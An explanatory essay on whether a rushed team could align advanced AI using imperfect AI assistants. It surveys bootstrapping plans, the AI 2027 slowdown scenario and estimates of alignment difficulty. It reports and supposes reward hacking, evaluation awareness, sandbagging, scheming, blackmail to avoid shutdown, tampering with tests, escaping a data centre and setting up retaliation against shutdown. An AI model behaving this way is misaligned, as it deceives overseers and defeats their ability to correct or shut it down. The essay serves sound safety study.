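# Whether AI alignment can be achieved quickly by teams relying on imperfect AI help

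## What the question asks

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so that it stays correctable and under human direction. Researchers use the word for everyday faults, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, and for much larger worries about superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built a superintelligence or knows how to align one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged this in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on the problem and now works at Anthropic, a rival developer, still called it unsolved in *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

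Many researchers hope to have AI systems do most of the remaining alignment research, mainly because they fear running out of time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work. He added that once AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems, human researchers, who are slow and scarce, will probably fall behind unless AI labour speeds up the safety work too. The question is whether a small team, with a competitor close behind and AI assistants it does not fully trust, could get the work done in weeks, months or a few years.

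### Why good behaviour on tests settles little

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous quantities of text. Then, in a method called reinforcement learning, they give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it towards whatever scored well. The adjustment depends only on the scores, so it favours anything that scores well, whether or not the developers wanted it. This can lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. For instance, a coding model can rig the tests instead of fixing the program. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. No honest answer could pass these tasks, so the figure doesn't show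 how often the model cheats in ordinary work. It does show what can happen when a model can't succeed honestly, as is true of some research problems.

Scoring also depends on people understanding what they score. OpenAI expected the techniques of 2023 to fail on superintelligence because they rely on human supervision, and humans would not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can still read what the models write and see where it goes wrong. Once they no longer can, he expects the job to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

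A model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave better than it does elsewhere, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that caused much of it. The finished model showed less evaluation awareness and also less misbehaviour. Leike concludes that the effect of evaluation awareness was small compared with the real progress made that year, but says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

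A much worse possibility is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues describe as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming system would do well on tests because that served its objective, so a good result could come from either a well-aligned system or a scheming one. The decisive experiment would be to put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does, but nobody can safely run it. Researchers instead study honesty tests, small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much these reveal about the powerful system.

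### What counts as quick, hurried and imperfect

"Quickly" here means anything from weeks to a few years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by how much political will there is, which affects how much time a developer gets for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, which is too long to count as quick, but the other scenarios all qualify. If the US government alone secures the time, he allows one to three years. A leading company acting by itself would have only its lead over its nearest rival, which he puts at two to nine months. With even less political will, a small internal team has to work with limited computing power and hardly any institutional support.

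In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, who works on safety at Anthropic, gives one reason to plan for so little time. He writes that an AI able to replace people in any remote job could also do AI research, and that substantially superhuman systems might follow within a few months or years. He considers this plausible enough to plan for but doesn't claim it is certain.

A "hurried team" means tens to hundreds of people with a rival close behind. OpenAI's best-known alignment team had about 25 members when it closed. Headcount probably matters less than the rival, because each month a leading company holds back its own progress to work on safety gives others time to catch up.

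The mildest form of "imperfect help" is an honest mistake, sometimes an odd one. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it under a file name containing the words "scheming test", so the model being examined can tell that it is a test. Overselling unfinished work and reward hacking are more serious. In the worst case, as Carlsmith describes it, an assistant might sabotage the research on purpose, or quietly withhold good work that it could have done.

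The same safeguard will not work across the whole range. A team can guard against honest mistakes by having several systems repeat an experiment and comparing the answers. A scheming assistant might anticipate the comparison, so the checks have to hold up even when the assistant is trying to defeat them. Definitions of "scheming" also vary. Some authors reserve the word for a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, while Bowkis and colleagues include any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Neither definition includes an isolated instance of reward hacking.

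### Two targets

Discussions of alignment often conflate aligning a system slightly more capable than today's, whose work specialists can mostly still follow, with the much larger job of aligning a superintelligence, whose reasoning might be beyond anyone. A hurried team may only need to do the smaller job, provided the resulting system can continue the work. Leike describes the goal as a model that is as good at alignment research as its makers, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

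Researchers call the resulting process alignment bootstrapping. Each generation of AI does the research that aligns the next, more capable one. As Bowkis and colleagues describe it, the process starts with Agent 0, a system that the team has good reason to think is not scheming. Agent 0 and the human researchers study how to align Agent 1 and produce a safety assessment, which is an overall judgement, with evidence, of how likely Agent 1 is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the team deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. Humans do a smaller share of the work at each step. The hope is that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the earlier agent can do the research needed to align it.

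A chain like this works only if the first link is sound and every later link holds. If it had ten links, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Real links would not be independent, though, and their odds could differ.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggests that a sufficiently aligned, wise and competent AI system would make its successors more so, and small initial faults would then shrink over the generations. He is fairly confident that something like this self-correction is possible, but much less sure how hard it is to reach a good enough starting point. Bowkis and colleagues see an opposing effect, because more capable agents do work that is harder to supervise, and if an agent invents a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw spreads to all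 the later research that optimises for it. Much of the disagreement about bootstrapping is over which effect is larger.

### The idea from 2022 to 2025

Leike proposed a version of this in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, under the title "A minimal viable product for alignment". In software, a minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. His version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He thought that judging an alignment idea is often easier than having one, so people could pick the best from many machine-made proposals. Such a system would also not need access to the open internet, which makes aligning it a narrower task than aligning a general assistant. The drawback he saw was that a system able to do alignment research might be very close to one that speeds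 up AI progress in general, and speeds it up more.

OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The company promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The host of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the same month, summed up the plan as building a trustworthy researcher of this kind and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

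The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that senior managers had routinely turned down its requests for more. One source said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20% or how to spread it over the four years. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions, but according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), it told reporters that it would integrate the work more deeply with its other research. The episode is poor evidence about whether automated alignment research can succeed, because the team never got far enough to find out, but it is rather better evidence about what a company will spend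 on safety after promising to.

In 2025, Carlsmith made Leike's idea more precise. He defines an "alignment MVP" as AI labour that safely performs all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one using human labour alone and one that builds an alignment MVP first. Building the MVP cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the research too. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also do it by building the MVP first. But they might be able to build the MVP and still be unable to build an aligned superintelligence without its help.

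This seems right, but it only ranks the routes. It doesn't show whether either would work, or how long the better one would take. Carlsmith himself says that research at top human level might not be enough, no matter how much of it is done, and that a team with a working MVP might still run out of time, staff or computing power. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He expects more trouble with the more philosophical parts of the subject, where people can check an argument only by thinking hard about it.

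He also distinguishes an alignment MVP from handover, the point at which people rely on an AI system's judgement for alignment work they can no longer fully check. A team could have excellent automated researchers and still review their output, stepping in only when something looked wrong. Greenblatt describes full handover more broadly, as AI systems doing virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, making the strategic decisions, and dealing with outside dangers such as a reckless rival. He thinks handover can happen gradually, with people trusting the systems on some tasks well before others.

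### Who relies on it, and where opinion stands

Despite the fate of Superalignment, the idea has become close to standard. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both rely on some form of alignment bootstrapping in their safety plans, and so does Bowman. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes such a plan in *What's the short timeline plan?*, which he wrote partly because he worried that so few detailed plans were public. Redwood Research published Joshua Clymer's plan for an imaginary developer named Magma. One of the plan's end points is to automate both AI development and safety work, after which the human technical staff can retire. Greenblatt's plan for a company with a lead of a few months also aims for a rapid handover, which he concedes might be "janky". He has in mind a rush like the one in AI 2027, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, a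 forecasting group.

The debate is about future models, and few participants think current ones are badly aligned. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a memo for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes.

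Leike thinks the approach is feasible and promising. He expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge through a series of small improvements to existing models, but warns that the problem, though solvable, has not yet been solved. Early experiments in which AI agents reduced known faults in other models give his view some support, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only faults that researchers can already measure.

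Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks alignment needs much more time, and told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the world should replace the present race with about a decade of slower, more open development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Greenblatt would also much prefer more time, but if a developer cannot get it, he thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option left, though a hugely risky one.

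Bowkis and colleagues think automated alignment research is likely to look successful while containing serious errors that nobody has noticed, even if no system is scheming. A team misled in this way would deploy the next system, which it could have held back if it had known the research had failed.

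## How a hurried team would go about it

### One round of the work

In alignment bootstrapping, the team repeats the same process for every new model. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. The team then uses the safety assessment to decide whether Agent N+1 can help prepare Agent N+2. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the assessment produces a single number, the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If that number is too low, the team holds Agent N+1 back and keeps working.

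As part of the assessment, the team also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge the research that Agent N+1 will soon produce on Agent N+2. A system with no hidden objective could still fail here if its work were too strange for anyone to evaluate or arrived faster than anyone could read it.

Humans do less of the work over time, and the work they do changes. In the early rounds, agents build test environments, watch other models for misbehaviour, and tune training methods to score better on some measure of alignment, while humans choose the measures and write the assessment. Later, the agents invent the measures and research directions and write more and more of the assessment, perhaps using concepts that no person would recognise. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human researchers at that stage to a funding body reading reports on its grants.

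The procedure therefore needs a trustworthy first agent and steps small enough for each agent to handle. Small steps take time because each needs its own research and assessment, so a team with a rival close behind is constantly tempted to take bigger ones.

If the team knows it has failed to find a way to align Agent N+1, the failure does little harm, because the team can refuse to deploy it. The team deploys Agent N+1 after a failed round only when it misses the failure, either because a scheming Agent N has sabotaged the research or because the research contains the honest but undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

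### The slowdown in AI 2027

The most concrete published account of a hurried team doing all this is a work of fiction, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes month by month how a leading American developer, called OpenBrain, might reach superintelligence by automating its own research. It has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and humanity loses control. In the other, the company slows down and its alignment team attempts something very close to the procedure above. Kokotajlo and colleagues later noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such systems when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

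By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, lets the company make as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would make in 70 weeks without AI. Agent-4 reasons in long strings of numbers, called "neuralese", rather than in words. Neither people nor the older Agent-3, whose job is to watch Agent-4, can follow this reasoning. Agent-3 then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned, and DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

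In October a whistleblower leaks the alignment team's memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

At this point OpenBrain has about ten researchers inside the project with a year or more of experience in aligning superhuman systems. It brings in several dozen from outside, which quintuples its expertise. The company also cuts off the memory that Agent-4's half a million copies share, so they have to write to one another in English. Weaker models search the messages for lies, and the team uses the lies to train a lie detector. The team then isolates copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and asks each one the same questions about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another, and the team discovers that Agent-4 had mostly solved how to read a neural network's internals and had hidden the results so that it could align its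 successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

What follows is the alignment strategy proper, which Kokotajlo and colleagues set out in an appendix in five steps:

1. Train and deploy Safer-1, a research agent that is misaligned but under control, because it has to think in plain English where people can read it.
2. Try different training environments on Safer-1, and read its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts) to see which of the intended goals and principles took hold and which did not.
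3. Train and deploy Safer-2, which has the same design but a better training environment, and is aligned as well as controlled.
4. Design, train and deploy Safer-3, a much smarter system built more like Agent-4. People can no longer read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can.
5. Repeat step 4 indefinitely, with each system overseeing a more powerful successor.

OpenBrain trains Safer-1 during October and has it working by November. In December hundreds more alignment researchers join, and in about a month they use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2. By February Safer-2 has helped produce Safer-3, and by April, six months after the work began, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is superintelligent.

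| System | Date in the story | Speed-up of AI research | Aligned? | Who can follow its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 70x | No, and scheming | Nobody overseeing it |
| Safer-1 | November 2027 | 20x | No | People |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 in October | Yes | People |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200x | The team thinks so | Safer-2 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not stated | Opinions on the team differ | Other AI systems, if anyone |

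In this story, AI systems do most of the intellectual work and all of the programming. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is why the team moves so fast, and that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years without AI. Their multipliers are roughly consistent with this. A month with Safer-1 at 20x equals 20 months of unaided research, and a month with Safer-2 at about 70x equals nearly six years. But the multipliers are for work on algorithms, and alignment research may speed up less because its results are harder to measure.

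The humans stay because they don't fully trust the AIs. They read the experiment reports and safety assessments, argue with each other, and try to find a safe way forward. By April they can't keep up with the hundreds of thousands of copies of Safer-4 working at 40 times human speed. AI systems have written most of the tests and safety assessment that the team relies on. Some of the staff ask for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. In the story, Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though the team had no way to be sure.

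Even the six months depend on government help. The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent by December. OpenBrain stays in contention only because the President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

*AI 2027* does not offer any of this as a plan. A notice on the project's website says that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and that its five authors do not endorse many of the choices in it. They call it their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, hard technical work and the right people winning power struggles. They also write that many developers, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. Thomas Larsen, one of the five, told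 Axios in July 2026 that their advice is still to take about a decade.

### Whether the team would get to start

Max Harms reviewed the scenario section by section in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his personal view. He admires the forecast as a whole but says the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", and he considers the race ending the only realistic one. Several of his objections concern events before anyone trains Safer-1.

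Harms thinks Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that a committee might vote to shut it down. He expects such a system to break out of its data centre as a precaution and to set up retaliation in case its makers try to switch it off. If a scandal did lead to a shutdown, he expects it to campaign for legal personhood, and he thinks several countries would be glad to host it.

In the scenario itself, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that Agent-4 has little reason to escape. As long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, eventually including the design of its own successor, so an escape would risk a great deal for little gain. Harms answers that Agent-4 would escape precisely to avoid the slowdown. Much depends on Agent-4's estimate of how likely a shutdown is. Waiting looks like a good bet in a company that has ignored every previous warning,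 but a worse one once the memo has leaked.

Harms also expects political leaders to treat a misaligned AI like an unruly subordinate and call for better oversight, when they need an AI with a different kind of mind. He thinks a country that went back to a weaker model would soon be overtaken, and that if both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere and start again. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get. He also disputes the idea of a single front-runner with rivals three months or more behind, because he sees the leading companies as nearly level and expects staff moves, gossip and published results to keep them so. If he is right, no company has a lead that would give it extra time for safety work.

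These objections concern politics and timing. Even if a team overcame them all, with a cooperative government and Agent-4 safely switched off, it would still need four technical assumptions to be true.

### What the technical plan takes for granted

Steps 1 to 3 all depend on people being able to read what the model is thinking. If they can't, Safer-1 is just another misaligned system, and nobody can tell which training environment worked. To keep the reasoning readable, the OpenBrain team removes the neuralese and never rewards the model for thoughts that look nice. It adds paraphrasers, programs that reword the reasoning as it is produced so that any code hidden in the phrasing is lost. It also uses separate copies of Safer-1 to plan large tasks, explain the plans and carry them out. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that systems approaching superhuman ability in AI research will need stronger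 measures than leaving the thoughts alone, but they expect somebody to have developed or at least explored such measures by 2027.

A model's written reasoning might not match the process that produces its answers, and experiments on current models give some cause for concern about this. Even if it matches perfectly, a model that thinks in English has to be capable enough to do the research. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as an assumption separate from the optimism about alignment. If only neuralese systems could manage research at this level, the team would have to invent another readable design before it could begin. The post forecast that models reasoning in English would stall well short of the level needed. Newer models have since outrun the trends behind that forecast, but whether models reasoning in English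 can reach that level is still an open question. In the story, keeping the reasoning readable slows OpenBrain's research from 70x to 20x, and the company accepts the loss, though it might not under more pressure from a rival.

The plan also assumes that a misaligned model can do useful alignment research, whereas the procedure of Bowkis and colleagues requires that Agent 0 not be scheming. OpenBrain trains Safer-1 in much the same environment that produced Agent-4, so it expects the same tendency towards deception and power-seeking. OpenBrain therefore relies on seeing what the model is doing instead of trusting it.

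Reading Safer-1's reasoning might well catch a plot that takes a lot of thinking, since the thinking would show. It is less clear that it would catch a lack of effort. In the scenario, Agent-4 does poor work only on the small fraction of alignment research that seems likely to succeed or to expose it, and does the rest properly. Someone reading Safer-1's reasoning might see a dull idea and have no way of knowing that the model could have had a better one. At the start, the team also enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because research now moves too fast for unaided people. The story therefore depends on the team controlling a system already under heavy suspicion while it helps build its own replacement.

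Then there is the search for a training method that works. The team tries many ideas in quick succession and compares what it wanted, as written in a document of goals and rules called the Spec, with what it finds in the chain of thought. It trains many misaligned models on the way to Safer-2. The appendix lists some of the techniques it might try:

- keeping the model from knowing, during parts of training, that it is an AI in training, which makes it harder to fake good behaviour;
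- having AI systems debate each other, so that training rewards true claims more reliably;
- attacking the model on purpose to find its faults, and studying other models built to have known faults;
- spending perhaps 40% of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%.

Harms's most important technical objection is to selecting hard for models that seem safe. He agrees that the team should avoid neuralese, add paraphrasers and not train the chain of thought directly. But he says that people who select this way are still committing what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", which is training a model against the signals that reveal its misbehaviour. Such training can remove the misbehaviour or only the signals. Rejecting every model whose thoughts look bad has a similar effect, even if nobody trains on the thoughts, because the remaining models include both good ones and ones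 whose faults don't show.

Suppose a team tries 100 training recipes, ten of which produce an aligned model, and that reading the chain of thought exposes 90% of the misaligned ones. Nine misaligned models will pass along with the ten aligned ones, so almost half the models that pass are misaligned. If only one recipe in the hundred works, about nine in ten of the models that pass are misaligned, even though the check is just as accurate. The share depends on how often the team's recipes work, and a hurried team has little idea how often that is.

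The approach can still work despite this objection if the team learns from each failure. Researchers who find out why a recipe produced a deceptive model can fix the cause rather than just discard the model and try again. Choosing among a hundred recipes also puts far less pressure on a model than millions of training updates would. But finding causes is slow, and the OpenBrain team has about a month.

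From step 4 onwards, the plan assumes that an older model can judge a newer one. People cannot read Safer-3, so they depend on Safer-2 to read it. This arrangement fails earlier in the same scenario. Agent-3 tests Agent-4, but the tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. The arrangement fails again in China, where DeepCent has older models test the misaligned DeepCent-2. The results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned, but American diplomats suspect that it tampered with them.

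Unlike Agent-3, which was misaligned and inclined to tell its overseers what they wanted to hear, Safer-2 is aligned, so it should at least be trying to give people an accurate picture. It also has to be capable of giving one. The jump from about 70x to 200x happens in roughly a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that anything above about 25x requires better judgement about which experiments to run than the best human researchers have. By that standard, Safer-2's judgement is already better than that of its human readers, even though they can read every word it writes. They would largely have to rely on Safer-2's assessment of whether the step to Safer-3 is small enough.

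### How the risk adds up

A team that accepts all four assumptions for one step must accept similar ones for the next. If *n* independent steps each succeed with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. The earlier figure of 60% for ten steps comes from this formula, and it changes a good deal with *n* and *p*.

| Chance of success at each step | Five steps all succeed | Ten steps all succeed |
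|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

By the same calculation, a team that wants 90% confidence that all ten steps will succeed needs almost 99% confidence in each one. Nobody has a way to measure a step's chance of success that precisely.

Failures that the team notices should not count in this calculation, since the team can stop and try again. If one step in 20 goes wrong but the team catches four out of five of those failures, only 1% of steps go wrong unnoticed, and the chance of completing ten steps without an unnoticed failure rises from 60% to 90%. Good detection therefore helps as much as good alignment technique, provided that the team stops when it finds a problem.

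Real steps are not independent, because the same people and closely related models work on all of them, with the same methods and many of the same assumptions. A sound method will probably work at several steps, and one with a hidden flaw will probably fail at several. For a given failure rate per step, this clustering makes the whole chain more likely to succeed. With ten steps that each have a 5% chance of failure, the chain would succeed 95% of the time if the failures always occurred together, but only 50% of the time if no two ever did. Clustering is much more plausible, so the 60% figure, which assumes independence, is probably too low.

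This is less comforting than it sounds, because a shared flaw also affects the checks. If Agent 1 and Agent 2 passed tests that rest on the same mistaken idea, the second pass adds hardly any evidence to the first. The team raises its estimate for the next step with each success, though it has only tested one idea repeatedly. The 95% used in the calculation may have come from those same tests.

Faults can also pass from one agent to the next. If Greenblatt is right that a good enough system would improve its successors, a small early fault need not ruin the chain, and the multiplication is too pessimistic. But a scheming agent would make its successors worse. Agent-4 planned to align its successor to itself while making it look faithful to the Spec. If such a plan succeeded once, every later assessment would come from systems with a reason to falsify it.

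A long run of good steps may also end suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training so that it does not change as intended. All earlier research that assumed no model could do this would immediately become unreliable, even if it had worked well for the team until then.

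## How hard alignment may be

The chance that each step succeeds depends on how much work alignment takes, which nobody knows. Researchers disagree about this far more than about how much time is available. Greenblatt guesses that a leading company's lead would be two to nine months, so his highest figure is less than five times his lowest. Guesses about the remaining work range from a little more of what developers already do to decades of new science, and some researchers allow that the problem may have no solution.

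### The range of estimates

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three cases for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic case, the methods available in 2023 are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate case, where it expected research to matter most. It also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

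People at Anthropic have since given different impressions. In January 2026 Leike wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, wrote in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, reports that Hubinger was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, over self-improving AI. Leike also considers alignment for superintelligence unsolved, so the two differ mainly over how much we can infer about later models from the good behaviour of present ones.

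Chris Olah, also at Anthropic, drew a five-level scale of how hard alignment might be: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the open question in mathematics of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that if alignment only requires training away faults that researchers can easily detect, it is no harder than building the steam engine. He thought it was still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, and was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

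*How hard a problem is alignment*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, tries to quantify this scale in person-years. A person-year is the work one person does in a year.

| Problem | Period | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | About 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | From the first rocket equation | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP | 55 years, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far |
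| AI safety and alignment | 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 so far |

These figures are rough estimates from language models, which disagreed about alignment for reasons the post's writer could not find. The writer takes the middle estimate of about 10,000 person-years for the work done so far and guesses that this is 10–20% of the total needed. If both guesses are right, between 40,000 and 90,000 person-years remain. The full range of estimates, 3,600 to 27,000, gives a remainder of about 14,000 to 243,000.

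The writer doubts that alignment is as big a project as Apollo. Rocketry had taken 10,000 person-years of work by about 1950, when American engineers were test-firing captured German V-2s and most informed people would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. Alignment seems to the writer to be further along than rocketry was then. But this comparison assumes that we can tell how far along alignment is, which is what people disagree about.

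At the pessimistic end, MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the world could need decades of dedicated research before it could end a global halt on advanced AI. Doing so safely would require justified confidence that progress would not lead to catastrophe, which is a much higher bar than a good chance of success. A team might align a system in two years and need another twenty to show that it had done so. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies must make AI millions of times safer to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors.

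### Why the problem may be tractable

Leike's optimism comes largely from watching developers scale up reinforcement learning. One long-standing fear was that heavy training of this kind would make models start scheming, and for a while the evidence seemed to support this fear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigged test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would readily blackmail people in staged scenarios to prevent a shutdown. Early in 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

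Anthropic's models then improved a great deal on automated auditing, the company's best overall measure. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, the agent tries to provoke the model into misbehaving, and a third model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

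The fixes were also simple. To stop models from doing things like blackmail, Anthropic added some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the scoring model. The misbehaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there in later releases.

This is good evidence that developers can remove a fault once they can measure it, but weaker evidence about faults they haven't found, and Leike calls the auditing measure very imperfect. Training can also make a model worse, and he thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable.

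Training on human text has helped too, because language models learn a good deal about human values from it. In 2019 leading researchers were debating whether an AI could understand those values at all, since the most impressive systems then learned by trial and error in simulations. A model that understands human values may not act on them, but the understanding gives developers something to build on. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately". He quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he expects current strategies to be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

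A hurried team can also aim for a system good enough to continue the alignment work. Leike argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too. This seems right, but it leaves open whether people could do it and how long it would take them.

### Why the hard part may not have started

Hubinger agrees that present models behave fairly well, but argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of two problems. The first is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. While people can read and judge a model's transcripts, researchers can check their methods against a correct answer, but he expects them to lose that ability.

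The second problem is making a model behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Researchers have seen failures of this kind, but the models made them easy to spot, for instance by writing their bad intentions in the chain of thought. At the start of 2024 Hubinger listed three ways in which it could become catastrophic, with his estimate for each:

- Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent all by itself (5–10%).
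- Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character from among the many that the model learned to imitate (10–15%).
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world creates an agent with its own long-term goals (20–25%).

By November 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5%, because larger models were still predictors of text. He remained worried about the other two. In his view, today's misbehaving models mostly imitate the AI villains of fiction, which is why they do crude things like blackmail. A more capable model could better imitate how a real superintelligence would behave, including how well it would hide.

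Hubinger worries most about the third danger. Companies will want models that can, for example, run a business for years, because such models would be very profitable. Training on such tasks rewards gathering resources and influence, and enough of this training may produce an agent with lasting goals. Such an agent would have a reason to look aligned, since this protects its goals from further training. Once it looks aligned it scores well, so training no longer pushes its goals in any direction, and they could be almost anything. Hubinger wrote that developers had done little training of this kind, though they were clearly moving towards it. If he is right, the improvements of 2025 are weak evidence about this danger.

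A reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputes that the evidence is so thin. It points out that today's systems are already quite intelligent and do not look like ruthless optimisers. It argues that models start out benign and that reinforcement learning selects only slightly for the traits Hubinger fears, so bringing them out would take an enormous amount of selection. The two sides therefore disagree about how much training on long tasks a model can take before its benign start stops mattering, which nobody has measured.

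Later evidence is less comforting than Leike's. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a set of lectures, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, so he is hardly hostile to current methods, but he calls the present fixes "promising but partial". His account doesn't contradict the drop to zero that Leike reports for one kind of misbehaviour, but it does make it risky to assume that the next kind will respond as well.

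The field also lacks a theory of when a training method will work. Hubinger expects that developers will eventually have to train a system correctly without being able to check whether they succeeded, so they would have to predict from the training alone how the model will behave in new situations. He lists this science of generalisation among the things researchers still need to develop.

### Small steps or a threshold

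Bootstrapping assumes that a method that worked on one system will probably work on a slightly more capable one. Nate Soares of MIRI argued against this in 2022, describing what he called the "sharp left turn". He expects AI systems at some point to become broadly capable quite suddenly, but he does not expect their alignment to carry over as well as their capabilities. Many of the properties that developers relied on would then break at around the same time.

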